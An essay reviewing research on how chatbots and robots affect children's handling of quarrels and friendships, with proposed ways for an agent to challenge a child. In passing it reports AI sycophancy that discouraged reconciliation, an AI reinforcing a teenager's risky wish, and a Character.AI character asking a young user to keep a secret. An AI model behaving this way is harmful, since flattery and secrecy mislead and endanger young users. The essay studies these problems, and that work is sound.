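Children too young to type usually talk to AI through a speaker or a toy. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, from the American research organisation Brookings, points out that children have long formed relationships with stuffed animals and television characters, but that conversational AI can respond to them as they speak. A five-year-old who argues with a teddy bear has to invent the bear's side, whereas a talking toy replies by itself, so the child may imagine less of what someone else wants.

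Toys and speakers do sometimes frustrate children. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* describes research in which children asked voice assistants many questions about fantasy creatures. Companies often programmed the assistants to answer "I don't know" when asked about Santa, the Easter bunny or the tooth fairy, which made the assistants seem less trustworthy to the children. These older assistants were much less fluent than today's chatbots. Still, children who get an unsatisfying answer may decide that the machine isn't very good and feel no need to reconsider their own ideas.

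Brookings describes one family's toy that told a five-year-old boy to find a charger when its battery ran out. He began searching the house, and the toy did not suggest asking a parent for help. The boy had to respond to a need other than his own, but he could have bargained with, refused or annoyed a playmate who wanted something fetched.

In experiments by van Straten and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, children felt less close to a social robot and trusted it less after it told them that it lacked human psychological capacities. Such disclosures might limit children's attachment to a toy, but they might also make children less willing to listen if the toy disagreed with them.

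None of these accounts covers how the children treated siblings or friends afterwards, and a boy who gives up on a speaker that doesn't understand him won't necessarily give up on a friend.

### Does chatbot use displace friendship?

If teenagers who confide in chatbots are lonelier than others, chatbots may be taking the place of friendships, or lonely teenagers may be more likely to turn to chatbots. Some children may also use a chatbot alongside their friendships, or to prepare for a conversation with a person.

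Evidence that chatbots displace conversations with people comes mostly from teenagers' own accounts. *The adaptive ecological trap*, an interview study of adolescents who had become dependent on AI, quotes a ninth-grade girl who kept some worries from her parents because telling them "might get me lectured". She seems to have confided in a chatbot instead, but this is displacement only if she would otherwise have told her parents or someone else. Drexel University (2026) reports that teenagers worry that attachments to companion chatbots are affecting their lives offline.

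Parents may not know whether a chatbot is taking their place. Researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland surveyed parents before a workshop on AI for their children, and only one believed their child had any experience with AI. The researchers found that many of the children were using it regularly.

The best evidence that chatbots supplement other support comes from a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of them were also getting help from friends, family or professional services, and about two-thirds still wanted more support. So very few had replaced people altogether, though the figures don't rule out that these students told their friends less than they would have without the chatbot. Among adults, Ibrahim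 and colleagues found that three weeks with an agreeable chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others.

A shy child might use a chatbot to rehearse social situations. In interviews cited by Kim and colleagues, some parents said conversational AI could let children practise difficult ones without embarrassment. Some of the American teenagers surveyed in 2025 said they had practised apologising this way and then used the skill in real life. But nobody has compared them with teenagers who hadn't practised, and some would probably have apologised anyway.

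There is more evidence that chatbots attract children who are already unhappy. In a Polish study of more than 400 children aged 9 to 14, those with anxiety disorders or generally poor well-being often looked for solutions to their problems online, including from generative AI, according to Science in Poland. Kim and colleagues cite a Danish study in which high school students who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than non-users and felt less supported by others. They also cite research that followed adolescents over time, which found that anxiety and depression at age 13 predicted a stronger tendency to use technology for company or escape later.

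If lonely children are more likely to confide in chatbots, a survey could find a large difference in loneliness between children who do and children who don't, even if chatbots make nobody lonelier. Suppose 100 of the 500 children in a school are lonely. Forty of the lonely children confide in a chatbot, as do 40 of the other 400. Half of the children who confide in a chatbot are then lonely, compared with 14% of those who don't.

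*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* summarises a four-week trial in adults by Fang and colleagues. The conditions the researchers assigned had no significant effect, according to the summary, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. If the researchers had looked only at how much people used the chatbot, they might have blamed it for loneliness it did not cause.

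A chatbot can both attract a lonely child and displace his contact with other children. A boy with no one to sit with at lunch may start talking to one for company, and then have less reason to risk approaching anyone. Ha and colleagues accept that teenagers who are disabled, live in rural areas or have little access to counselling may benefit from AI because other help is hard to get. A sympathetic reply could also comfort a bullied child, even if it doesn't stop the bullying.

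### Would the effects on adults be larger or smaller in children?

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, adults who received approval from a chatbot were less willing to make up after a quarrel than those who received disapproval. Approval could affect a child more than an adult, partly because the child may think the chatbot knows better than she does. It had more effect on adults who considered the chatbot objective, and about half of the children at Uppsala thought the AI knew more than their parent. In the experiment with four- to six-year-olds and a music machine, agreement from an adult raised children's confidence much more if they believed the adult was an expert. But those children were thinking about how a machine works, and a child who believes a chatbot knows everything about planets may not believe it knows who was unfair at break.

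Children have had less time than adults to form settled expectations of other people. A woman of 38 has probably had friends who told her she was wrong and stayed friends with her. If a chatbot tells her that a good friend would never criticise her, she has reason to doubt it. A ten-year-old has fewer such experiences to compare with the chatbot's claim, and she may keep using chatbots for years while she is still working out what friends owe each other. This is a good reason to study children separately, but nobody has measured whether their expectations are easier to change.

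Young children may also be less able to stay detached during a conversation. *Brain scans suggest first graders don't engage their control networks like adults* (Dolan, 2026) describes a small imaging study in which six-year-olds talking to ChatGPT did not coordinate the brain's control networks as adults did. The researchers take this as a reason for adults to guide children who use chatbots. The study isn't evidence that children are more easily flattered, since their brains would probably also differ from adults' during a conversation with another person.

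But children also meet a lot of disagreement that a chatbot can't prevent. Whatever a chatbot tells the girl in the evening, her brother can laugh at her version over breakfast, and the boy can complain to their teacher, who may make her let him in. Adults can leave a quarrel unresolved for months if neither wants to apologise, but two children in the same class have to see each other the next morning, and an adult often insists that they sort it out. Whether children repair a friendship may therefore depend less on their willingness to do so than it does for adults.

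Most children also seem to have less exposure than the adults in the three-week trial, who had about four conversations a week and showed small effects. Few of the children in Common Sense Media's March survey discussed feelings or personal problems with AI even once a week. Effects could still build up over a longer period, or be larger with a companion that remembers the child.

The balance probably changes with age. A six-year-old usually has an adult nearby, and often needs one to use a chatbot. A 15-year-old can talk to one in bed at midnight, and her teachers are much less likely to hear about her quarrels or make her settle them. She has more experience of friendship than the six-year-old, but she may be having her first serious arguments with a boyfriend. She has had no more practice at those than a younger child has had at quarrels with friends.

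Contact with people who disagree protects children, but some get little of it. A girl who has two brothers and eats lunch with a crowd of classmates will hear other opinions whether she wants them or not. A boy who is taught at home, has no siblings and rarely sees other children could go much longer without hearing anyone question what a chatbot says about him.

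## Can disagreement from a machine teach what disagreement from a person teaches?

A boy who is taught at home and rarely hears anyone question his chatbot might be better off if the chatbot questioned him. Ibrahim and colleagues got a chatbot to challenge adults just by changing its hidden instructions, so one that does this need not be hard to build. Whether he would learn the same things from it as from arguing with a friend depends on which parts of a disagreement children learn from.

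### What a disagreement consists of

The friend the girl sent away from the fort can give her at least six things by objecting, but a machine can give her only some of them.

| Part of the disagreement | What her friend supplies | What a machine can supply |
|---|---|---|
| A contrary view | He says he knocked down only one wall, by accident | Another view, though it has to guess at the facts |
| A demand for reasons | He asks why he can't play | The same demand |
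| Information about how her act landed | He goes off and sits by himself | A prediction, or a simulated character's reaction |
| A partner with needs | He wants to play too | An imitation of needs |
| A relationship she could lose | He may find another friend | Very little, since the app will answer again tomorrow |
| Repair that matters to both sides | Each of them gets a friend back | Practice in what to say |

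A machine can ask a child for her reasons as well as a person can, and it can keep asking indefinitely. It is less useful for showing her how something she said to a boy affected him, because it wasn't there. It could ask her what he did next, or tell her how most children would feel, but only he can tell her that the worst part was hearing it in front of the others.

Her father has to guess at the boy's feelings too. But he has needs of his own, and she can hurt or anger him and make up with him afterwards. In this respect, even a chatbot that disagreed with her would be more like a stranger giving advice than like anyone in her life.

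### The argument that nothing is at stake

Some critics think the parts a machine lacks are the ones that matter most. Their argument can be laid out like this:

1. Children learn to handle disagreement partly because it can cost them something. A friend may be hurt, or stop being a friend.
2. A machine has nothing at stake. It wants nothing from the child and loses nothing if she leaves.
3. The child has nothing at stake either, because she can close the app and find it just as friendly tomorrow.
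4. So neither of them risks anything, and they have nothing to repair.
5. So disagreeing with a machine cannot teach her what disagreeing with a person would.

The first premise is plausible for apologising and making up, since a child with nothing to lose has little reason to do either. It is less plausible for reasoning, because the children in the experiments with boxes, puppets and stories about sharing had very little to lose, and many of them still thought harder.

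The second premise may matter less than it seems, because a child responds to what she believes. A five-year-old who thinks she has hurt a talking toy's feelings may feel sorry and apologize. But she would be learning from a false belief, and she might later decide that the apology had been silly.

The third premise is too strong. Children can become attached to a companion and lose it, as some teenagers may have done when Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. But that loss had nothing to do with how they had treated the character, so it could not teach them how to keep a friend.

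Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion applies only to some of what children learn. For example, a machine that cannot teach a girl how it feels to nearly lose a friend might still teach her to notice that "always" is an exaggeration.

### Turkle's version

The best-known advocate of this argument is Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT who has studied people's relationships with computers since the late 1970s. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, a new preface to her 2015 book on conversation, she writes that when you tell a machine your troubles, it "has no stake in the conversation", "takes no risk" and "has no commitment". She believes that people need friction and pushback because they come to understand others by dealing with the differences between them.

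Turkle also told CNN that "what AI offers is connection without vulnerability," according to MIT News. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she says people tell her they like chatbot friendships because these take the stress out of relationships. With such a friend, she says, there is "no fear of being left behind." She worries that people who get used to this become less willing to be vulnerable, or to respect vulnerability in others.

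MIT News' *Getting too close to an AI chatbot?* quotes Turkle as saying that children build an inner life by taking in the people around them, and that with a chatbot "there is nothing to bring inside". A girl who has often argued with her grandmother, for example, may imagine her grandmother's objections before she does something unkind. Turkle's point is that a chatbot gives a child no caring person to imagine in this way.

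A chatbot that disagreed more would not satisfy Turkle. She objects to machines that pretend to care, whatever they say, and in an interview with Laine Perfas (2026), *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, she calls their use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots". Her evidence comes from decades of fieldwork and interviews, which can show why people are drawn to machines but not how much a child would learn from arguing with one.

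In Behavioral Scientist's *The Assault on Empathy*, Turkle says that children can learn chess from a machine but cannot learn empathy from machines that have none. Her comparison also supports the opposing view, because children learn from losing to a chess program that doesn't care whether it wins. Storybooks have no empathy either, but teachers use them to get children thinking about other people's feelings, as the Swiss programme on exclusion did. Disagreement seems to involve both kinds of learning, since children have to work out whether a rule is fair, which is a little like chess, and also care that a friend is upset, which takes empathy.

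### What practice without stakes can do

The best reply to Turkle is that some of the benefits of disagreement come from the reasoning alone. A scripted puppet that couldn't offer or withdraw friendship still changed how four- and five-year-olds judged fairness, at least for half an hour, though a person operated it.

Adults have gained from practising conflict with a machine. *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes Rehearsal, a system that Shaikh and colleagues built on a language model. Rehearsal plays the other person in a conflict, suggests replies and comments on the user's choices. Practising with it doubled the use of cooperative strategies.

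A machine can also help with a quarrel it isn't part of. The same paper describes an experiment by Shen, Slovak and Jung, in which a small robot called Keepon sat with preschool children as they played. When an argument broke out, the robot interrupted with a noise to get their attention, then guided them towards settling it constructively. A person controlled the robot from out of sight. The children were still arguing with each other over things they wanted, so the disagreement kept the parts that a machine can't supply.

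### Lilo, a rehearsed quarrel

In *Lilo*, Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a chatbot that argues with children. Lilo is a Hebrew-language program, designed at the University of Haifa, that looks like WhatsApp. The child joins a chat in which two AI characters are already quarrelling. Sagi won't invite his good friend Reut to his "boys only" birthday party. He is stubborn and dismissive, and she says how hurt she is.

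A third character, a mentor also called Lilo, writes only to the child. The mentor uses traffic-light colours: red to tell her to stop and think about what she has written, yellow to ask her to consider the other side, and green to praise her for handling something well.

After each message, another AI agent decides who should answer and how difficult Sagi and Reut should be. Both characters begin at the hardest of four levels. They become easier to deal with if the child writes two or three constructive messages in a row, for example by proposing a compromise. Aggressive messages don't change the level. The characters' behavior therefore gives the child contingent feedback. The mentor's feedback was mixed. Of its 181 comments in the study, 46% were green, 39% yellow and 15% red.

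One safety feature removes part of what a quarrel could teach, because the child never sees a character react to the cruellest things she writes. If she writes an insult, such as "You're so annoying, everyone thinks so", the program marks it in red and does not pass it on to Sagi and Reut, who carry on as if she had not written it. The mentor then explains the problem.

Elbaum and colleagues tried Lilo with 28 children aged 9 to 11, all of whom used WhatsApp with classmates. Nearly all had a parent with a university degree. Each child joined one video call of about an hour, spent about 18 minutes in the chat and sent ten messages on average. An experimenter asked each child the same questions before and after the chat. The table gives the averages for the 26 children with complete answers, on a scale from 1 to 7.

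| Question | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to cope when someone is unpleasant to them (higher is better) | 4.85 | 5.77 | Yes |
| Able to respond when someone is unpleasant to another child (higher is better) | 4.58 | 5.38 | Yes |
| Ease of spotting unpleasant behaviour (lower is better) | 2.50 | 2.23 | No |

The children became more confident, but what they said they would do hardly changed. Their most common choices for responding to an insult were still to settle it privately and to get help. The study had no comparison group, and the children gave these ratings aloud to the adult running the session. Elbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have wanted to please, or may have gained confidence just from spending an hour thinking about such situations.

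The study does not show that the practice carried over to real quarrels, since nobody looked at the children's group chats afterwards or asked their friends. Research on adults gives some reason for hope, because people who practised with Rehearsal used more cooperative strategies in an actual conflict than people who only received teaching materials. But what improved among the children who used Lilo was confidence, and in a randomised trial of IMBUE, another system for adults, improvements in skill carried over to new situations while improvements in confidence did not.

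The children were also trying to settle somebody else's quarrel. None of them had sent a friend away or had to admit being unfair, so they practised mediating with Lilo, which hurts a child's pride less than apologising. The girl with the fort would need a version in which she was the one who had refused.

In interviews, several children saw the lack of consequences as an advantage. One girl said that if you write something bad to people you know, they can "hold it against you, even a week later", but that an AI won't judge you. Another said she had failed to make peace between her friends that day and thought she now knew better how to do it. The absence of risk that Turkle objects to made it easier for these children to try things out. They may be right that such practice helps, but they would still have to handle disagreements with real friends.

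The children noticed that the simulation was unrealistic. One boy found the characters too stubborn, because he can usually persuade his real friends. A girl who used the word "empathetic" pointed out that real children would have remarked on such a grown-up word. If characters are harder or easier to persuade than real friends, a child may learn tactics that work only on the characters.

Some children wanted Lilo's help with their own quarrels as they happened. Elbaum and colleagues advise against combining the two uses, partly because bad advice could do harm in a real quarrel. They cite an experiment in which school students who practised maths with an AI that gave finished solutions later scored lower than students who had never used one. An AI that gave only hints did not have this effect.

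### Imaginary companions that argue

Children's imaginary companions suggest that children would keep an AI companion that opposed them, although developers might worry that they wouldn't. Marjorie Taylor, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and her colleagues have interviewed hundreds of children, parents and other adults about imaginary companions, which can be invisible friends or toys with personalities. *Imaginary Companions* (Taylor and Mottweiler, 2008) reports that about 65% of children have had one by the age of seven, or 37% if we count only invisible ones.

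Children often describe invented friends who are disobedient, bossy or argumentative, though adults tend to assume that such friends would always agree and obey. Many are kind and obedient, but others turn up when they like, refuse to share, and want to play something else. One child complained, "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair." Taylor and Mottweiler do not say what share of invented friends behave like this, and most of the families they studied were white and middle-class.

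Of 86 children with invisible friends, 83 gave no sign of thinking that the friend actually existed. Such companions can also last for months. Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993), in *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions*, interviewed a small group of four-year-olds twice, about seven months apart, and found that their descriptions of imaginary companions were as stable as their descriptions of real friends.

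At least some children choose to imagine being opposed. They may enjoy the drama, or be replaying their frustrations with real playmates. They also give their imaginary companions needs and plans of their own, the part of a disagreement that chatbots mostly lack. One child's invisible friend, for example, was a 160-year-old businessman who visited between trips to Portland and Seattle.

A child who enjoys it when an imaginary companion disagrees with her may not want to hear that she was unfair to a friend. She decides what the companion objects to, and can make it give in or disappear. A chatbot might object to something she would rather not discuss.

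Children with imaginary companions tend to have better social understanding and be less shy. If the companions contribute to this, children can learn something from a partner they know isn't real and that has nothing at stake. But children who are already good at imagining other minds may simply be more likely to invent a companion.

### When children give in to a machine

A companion that disagrees might also be too persuasive. If a child accepts whatever it says, she misses the reasoning that makes disagreement useful, as Piaget thought children did when they obeyed adults.

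*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would go along with robots that were plainly wrong. It used a task that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. Participants hear everyone else in the group answer, then say which of three lines is the same length as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all give the same wrong answer.

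The researchers tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school near Plymouth, England. About half did the task alone, and the rest sat with three small humanoid robots. Children who sat with the robots did worse than those who worked alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. Only two wrong answers were possible, so about 50% would have matched by chance.

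That 74% is the share of mistakes that matched the robots' answer, not the share of children who went along with the robots. The published test statistic corresponds to 48 matching answers among 65 mistakes, in 264 rounds. The children therefore usually relied on their own judgment. They gave the robots' wrong answer in about 18% of rounds, and some of those answers may have been ordinary errors. The study didn't test children alongside other children, so it can't show whether robots pressure a child more or less than classmates would.

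Among 60 adults who took the same test, human companions lowered accuracy but robots did not. This difference between children and adults may not hold in general. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites a study by Salomons and colleagues in which people did conform to a group of robots on a different version of the task. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people conform less to robots than to humans when they judge simple things by eye, but robots' opinions carry more weight when the answer is uncertain, as when people judge emotions. Judging whether a friend was hurt or only sulking is much less certain than judging the length of a line.

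Robots can be more persuasive when they give reasons. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025) had 40 Swedish high school students, with an average age of nearly 18, discuss eight statements about electric circuits with a talking robot. The students had covered the subject in class. Each student judged whether a statement was true, heard the robot's view and four arguments for it, and then gave a final answer. The robot argued for the wrong answer on two of the easiest statements.

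Students initially disagreed with the robot in 139 cases and later adopted its answer in 117 of them. On the two questions where the robot was wrong, they switched to its answer in 34 of 45 disagreements. Stronger students were no better at resisting. On four questions where the robot was right, the researchers varied how certain it sounded. Students who had initially disagreed switched to its answer 94% of the time when it sounded certain and 71% of the time when it sounded unsure.

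Students with more experience of language models were also more likely to give way when the robot was wrong. The researchers tested many traits, so this could be a chance result. The experiment had no human making the same arguments, so the students might have yielded to a confident classmate just as often.

These questions had factual answers, and a girl knows more about her own friends than most students know about circuits. But a chatbot that argued well could talk her out of a sound judgement as easily as an unsound one. If the boy really had been hitting people, she would be right to keep him out, and a persuasive argument for inviting him back could do harm.

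### Does an arguing companion attract more attachment?

A companion that argues may also seem more like a person. One boy who used Lilo said the characters felt real because they reminded him of children who don't get along. If children become more attached to characters that seem real, making a companion less agreeable could strengthen the bond that worries its critics.

Children might instead become less attached to a companion that sometimes told them they were wrong. Another child thought the characters' stubbornness made them less believable, and in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, adults felt better understood by an agreeable AI than by a neutral one.

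Elbaum and colleagues did not measure attachment or how real the characters seemed, and the two experiments on yielding to robots did not measure attachment either, so the question remains open. A single session would be a poor test anyway, since attachment usually takes longer to develop.

A better-known way to make children attached to a machine is to give it needs. Turkle began studying this with Tamagotchis, toy creatures from the 1990s that children had to feed and look after, and concluded that "we love what we nurture". A developer who wanted to answer the argument about stakes could build a companion that sulked after an insult and stayed away until the child apologised. The child might get some practice in repairing a relationship, but she would also have a new reason to keep going back to the app and to feel guilty when she didn't.

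## How should an agent challenge a child?

A companion can challenge a child much as many parents do when a child admits to having hurt a friend, without sulking or pretending to be hurt. Medical Xpress' *How mothers help children explore right and wrong* (2014) describes a study in which Holly Recchia and colleagues observed 100 mothers talking with their children, aged 7, 11 or 16, about such an incident. The mothers acknowledged the harm but did not treat it as proof of what the child was like. They pointed out good intentions, praised apologies, and asked what the child could do next time. An observational study like this does not show whether such conversations change how children behave.

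### Five steps

These conversations and the research on disagreement suggest a procedure for replying to a child who describes a quarrel or an unkind act:

1. Acknowledge the feeling, because a child who expects criticism is less likely to say what happened.
2. Find out what happened and what the child was trying to do, because children judge their own unkind acts more leniently than similar acts by others.
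3. Bring in the absent person's view, because children who feel sorry for someone tend to treat that person more kindly.
4. Ask for a reason, or say plainly that the act was unfair, because a puppet that did either led four- and five-year-olds to fairer choices.
5. Point the child back to someone she can talk to, because a chatbot can't make up with her on her friend's behalf.

The steps come from separate studies, most of them about parents. These studies don't show that the whole sequence works, or that it would work for a chatbot.

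Starting with the feeling is standard advice in emotion coaching, a way of teaching parents to respond to children's emotions. *Trauma-Focused Tuning in to Kids* describes a programme that encourages parents to notice and empathise with an emotion before they solve the problem or set limits. In *The Tuning in to Kids parenting program delivered online improves emotion socialization*, Burkhardt, Röösli and Müller (2024) randomly assigned 141 parents of children aged three to six to this programme or a waiting list, and found that it improved the children's behaviour. But they tested the programme as a whole, so the result can't show that the order of these steps matters.

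A sympathetic start may also make teenagers more willing to confide. Main, Lougheed and colleagues (2018) cite research in which adolescents told their parents less if they expected them to criticise them or dismiss their emotions. *Parental listening when adolescents self-disclose* (Weinstein, Huo and Itzchakov, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,001 adolescents aged 13 to 16 watched videos of a teenager confiding in a parent, in one case about having vaped. The participants expected to feel better if the parent listened attentively. Weinstein told the University of Reading that nobody knows how often such expectations come true.

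The second step matters because children tend to judge a hurtful act less harshly when they did it themselves. Wainryb, Brehl and colleagues (2005), in *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, asked 112 children, from preschool to tenth grade, to describe one time a peer had hurt them and one time they had hurt a peer. Most judged the act wrong when they were the victim, but nearly half judged it acceptable, or partly so, when they were the perpetrator. Each child told both kinds of story, so the difference can't be explained by some children being kinder than others.

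When the children were the ones who had hurt someone, they also kept switching between their own experience and the other child's. So the girl with the fort may already have noticed her friend's reaction, and a question could bring this out. *Moral Socialization in Mother-Child Conversations about Hurting Siblings and Friends* (Scirocco, 2014) reviews research on the questions parents ask. Asking a child what she was trying to do helps her see that her own wishes led to the harm. Asking how she knew the other child was upset draws her attention to signs she can look for again.

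The best evidence for the third step comes from *The influence of empathic concern on prosocial behavior in children*, in which researchers used a sad video to make children feel sorry for a partner. Both three-year-olds and five- to six-year-olds then behaved more kindly towards that partner. A chatbot has no such video, and it would be guessing if it said the boy was heartbroken. It is safer to ask the girl what he did next.

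Sometimes a child also needs a plain statement. A toddler who falls off a couch learns from the pain, but a toddler who hits somebody doesn't feel the pain it causes. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* argues that toddlers therefore depend on other people's reactions to learn that hurting others is wrong. A ten-year-old already knows that hitting is wrong, but may not have considered that sending a friend away can hurt him. Explaining the harm seems to work better than dwelling on punishment, which Scirocco's review calls ineffective for moral learning. *The Associations between Perceived Parenting Styles, Empathy, and Altruistic Choices* cites a study in which children whose parents used this kind of explanation were more empathic, and more empathic children were kinder to others. The influence may also run the other way, because parents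 may find it easier to reason with kinder children.

The last step may need a different emphasis for friends than for siblings. Scirocco compared how 34 mothers talked with their seven-year-olds about hurting a friend and about hurting a younger sibling. The mothers brought up repair and the future of the relationship more often when the victim was a friend, perhaps because friendships can end. When the victim was a sibling, they more often called the act wrong and encouraged the child to explore feelings of guilt.

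### One case at ages 5, 10 and 15

Suppose three children, aged five, ten and 15, have each excluded a friend who "always ruins things". The five-year-old kept him out of a cushion fort, the ten-year-old is the girl from the playground, and the 15-year-old left him out of a group chat about a day at the beach. When asked, the two younger children each say that the friend once knocked down a wall by accident and that he went off alone today. The 15-year-old says that the friend started an argument on the last trip and that he found out about this one from photos.

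All the replies in this table are invented illustrations. Nobody has tested them on children.

| Reply | Age 5 | Age 10 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | "It's your fort! You choose who comes in." | "It makes sense to protect what you built. You can choose who you play with." | "You don't owe anyone an invitation. You're allowed to protect your peace." |
| Scolding | "That was naughty. Nice children share." | "That was mean. You should be ashamed of yourself." | "Leaving people out is bullying. I thought you were more mature than that." |
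| Challenging, at first | "It's horrible when your fort falls down. What did he do when you said no?" | "It's maddening when someone wrecks what you've built. What happened last time, and what did he do when you said no today?" | "It sounds as if you were dreading another day like the last one. What happened then? Does he know why you left him out?" |
| Challenging, once the child has explained | "He broke it by accident, and then he was all alone. It wasn't fair to keep him out. Can you and Dad think of a job for him in the fort?" | "I've only heard your side, but if it was one wall and an accident, keeping him out sounds unfair. What would he say about it? You could ask him tomorrow, or talk to your dad first." | "You can choose who you spend a day with. But he found out from photos. What could you tell him that he'd think was fair? Someone who knows you both might help you work it out."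 |

The agreeing replies leave the friend out. The scolding replies at least tell the child that she did something wrong, but they criticise her character and don't help her put it right.

An agent should ask a five-year-old one question at a time and then give a plain judgement, because disagreement and a demand for reasons together may have been too much for the children who met Li and Tomasello's puppet. The mothers in Recchia's study also prompted younger children more than older ones and kept to concrete details with them.

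According to Recchia, 16-year-olds need less help understanding why they hurt someone or what effect it had, but they still need support with the complexities of relationships. In its reply to the 15-year-old, the agent therefore accepts that she may choose who she spends time with and asks about the way she did it. If she avoids the question, the agent can say that letting him find out from photos was unkind.

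An agent that went through all five steps after every complaint would soon become tiresome. In Lilo, the simulated group chat, Elbaum and colleagues limited the mentor's messages to 60 words and let it stay silent when a child needed no guidance. Even so, one boy found it "kind of annoying" to be told to pay attention to all kinds of other things.

### Disagreeing, asking questions or staying neutral

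An agent that disagrees directly is easy to understand and gives the child something to argue with, provided she feels free to argue back. But the agent can be wrong about what happened, and a child who thinks it knows everything may give in. Older children may mind bluntness more. Jambon and Smetana (2014) cite research showing that, as children grow up, they become more forgiving of lies that spare someone's feelings and less forgiving of blunt truth-telling.

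Questions are safer when the agent knows little, and they leave the reasoning to the child. In the four-year study by Walker and colleagues, children's moral reasoning developed more when parents and peers drew out the children's opinions. However, a question can be a disguised verdict. Most ten-year-olds know that "Do you think that was kind?" has only one acceptable answer. Children may also want more help than questions give. Two of those who tried Lilo asked for more concrete help, such as ready-made phrases to send.

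A neutral agent would only describe how each child might see the quarrel. This suits a difference of opinion, such as whether to play football or build forts. It is less suitable when one child has been cruel, because giving both sides equal weight makes the cruelty seem open to debate. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, adults often took neutral replies as approval, and children might do the same.

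The experiments that compared some of these styles used adults or children aged four and five, so they don't show which would work best with a 10-year-old or a 15-year-old. For now, it seems sensible to start with questions, and to disagree openly once the child's own account shows she was unfair.

### What parents and experts look for

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, asked American adults to judge excerpts from real Character.AI conversations. The researchers chose eight excerpts from 253 conversation logs donated by 11 users aged 13 to 21. They held 26 interviews, including five pilots with experts. In the main study, eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology commented on up to four excerpts each as they read. Most interviews took two to three hours, though four of the experts completed only part of the study.

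The experts tended to ask what skills a teenager was practising, and they listed setting boundaries, refusing, asking for help, naming emotions, and handling and repairing conflict. Parents paid more attention to the content of a conversation and to whether its values matched those they taught at home. In the fort example, an expert might ask whether the girl had practised seeing her friend's side, while a parent might ask whether the chatbot had said what they would have said about sharing.

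The two groups also judged risk differently. Parents tended to consider a conversation dangerous as soon as one worrying thing came up, whereas experts looked for patterns over time. So if an agent challenged a child with one clumsy reply, a parent might object, while an expert might accept it if the child was learning to handle quarrels.

Several participants wanted something like the procedure above. One expert warned against telling a teenager "yes, you should" or "no, you shouldn't" without knowing the background, and preferred asking about goals and feelings. Participants welcomed affirmation that helped a young person feel heard, but worried when it reinforced a harmful idea. One described an AI that kept supporting a teenager's wish to return to an ex despite clear risks. Another participant defended listening without comment, because friends and parents are often too quick to give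 opinions and try to fix things.

The contrast between parents and experts is less clear than it sounds, because Yu and colleagues counted parents who were also experts as experts and recruited everyone through an online platform for paid research. They interviewed no teenagers, so the study shows only what adults think would help.

### Recommendations for teenagers

Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, makes recommendations for systems used by 13- to 18-year-olds. They draw on consultations with companies, researchers and young people, a two-day workshop, and a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum, an international diplomacy event. The workshop participants agreed on seven limits for users under 18, three of which bear directly on challenge:

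- A system should not agree so consistently that it discourages a teenager from reflecting.
- It should reply cautiously when it knows little about the situation.
- It should direct a teenager who mentions self-harm to human help instead of deepening the conversation.

The other limits rule out romance, exclusivity, confusion about whether the system is human, and tricks that make it hard to leave.

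Like Piaget, Neugnot-Cerioli argues that other people's unexpected reactions prompt young people to revise their assumptions, but she relies on brain and learning research. An agreeable chatbot would produce fewer such surprises. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many surprises a teenager needs or whether a chatbot can supply them. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that the recommendations in her report reflect expert judgement and don't prove long-term effects. Her report also cites Kim and colleagues' experiment on friend-like chatbots as independent support, although Pilyoung Kim contributed to the report.

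In one workshop exercise, participants compared two replies to a teenager who had fought with her best friend and said the friend got jealous when she talked to others. Both replies gave the same advice about staying calm and setting boundaries. The warmer one also said the AI had gone through the same thing at her age, and asked her to come back and tell it what the friend said next. Participants considered this version riskier even though the advice was sound.

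The preferred reply also has a weakness. It suggests that the teenager ask her friend to feel secure "without controlling who I talk to", but nobody has established that the friend was controlling. She may have been upset because the teenager had ignored her all week. Under the workshop's own rule about limited context, the reply should have asked what the fight was about.

### When challenge is wrong or has to wait

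A child who is sobbing or panicking can't take in much, so the agent can wait until she is calmer to discuss her part in the quarrel. If she mentions suicide or self-harm, the agent should stop discussing the quarrel and help her reach a person or a crisis service. Adults disagree about when to alert parents. Most of Yu and colleagues' experts would alert them only in a crisis. One would suggest a helpline after a passing mention and tell parents if the mentions became a pattern. Parents wanted to hear about much more, including bullying, drugs and sex. One expert replied that no teenager would feel safe confiding in a system that passed everything on.

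When a child discloses abuse, the third and fourth steps could do serious harm. If a girl says her uncle hits her, asking how he sees it implies he may have a good reason, and asking her to justify herself implies she is to blame. The fifth step also needs care, because the person at home may be the abuser or may protect him. The agent should take her seriously, avoid questioning her at length, and help her reach a safe adult or a child-protection service. It must never ask her to keep a secret, as one Character.AI character did with a young user.

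Bullying calls for similar caution, since a bullied child doesn't need practice at seeing the bully's side. One of the experts suggested that the agent first express sympathy, then ask whether the child has told an adult or a friend. A parent can raise the matter with the school, but a chatbot can't.

An agent should also not challenge a teenager's identity, such as her faith or her attraction to girls, though it can object if she mocks a classmate's religion. One expert suggested asking, "What does your family think?", so that the agent could support her while recognising her family's views. That question could help her prepare for a difficult conversation, but it could also push her towards telling parents who would punish her, so the agent should first ask whether she feels safe talking to them.

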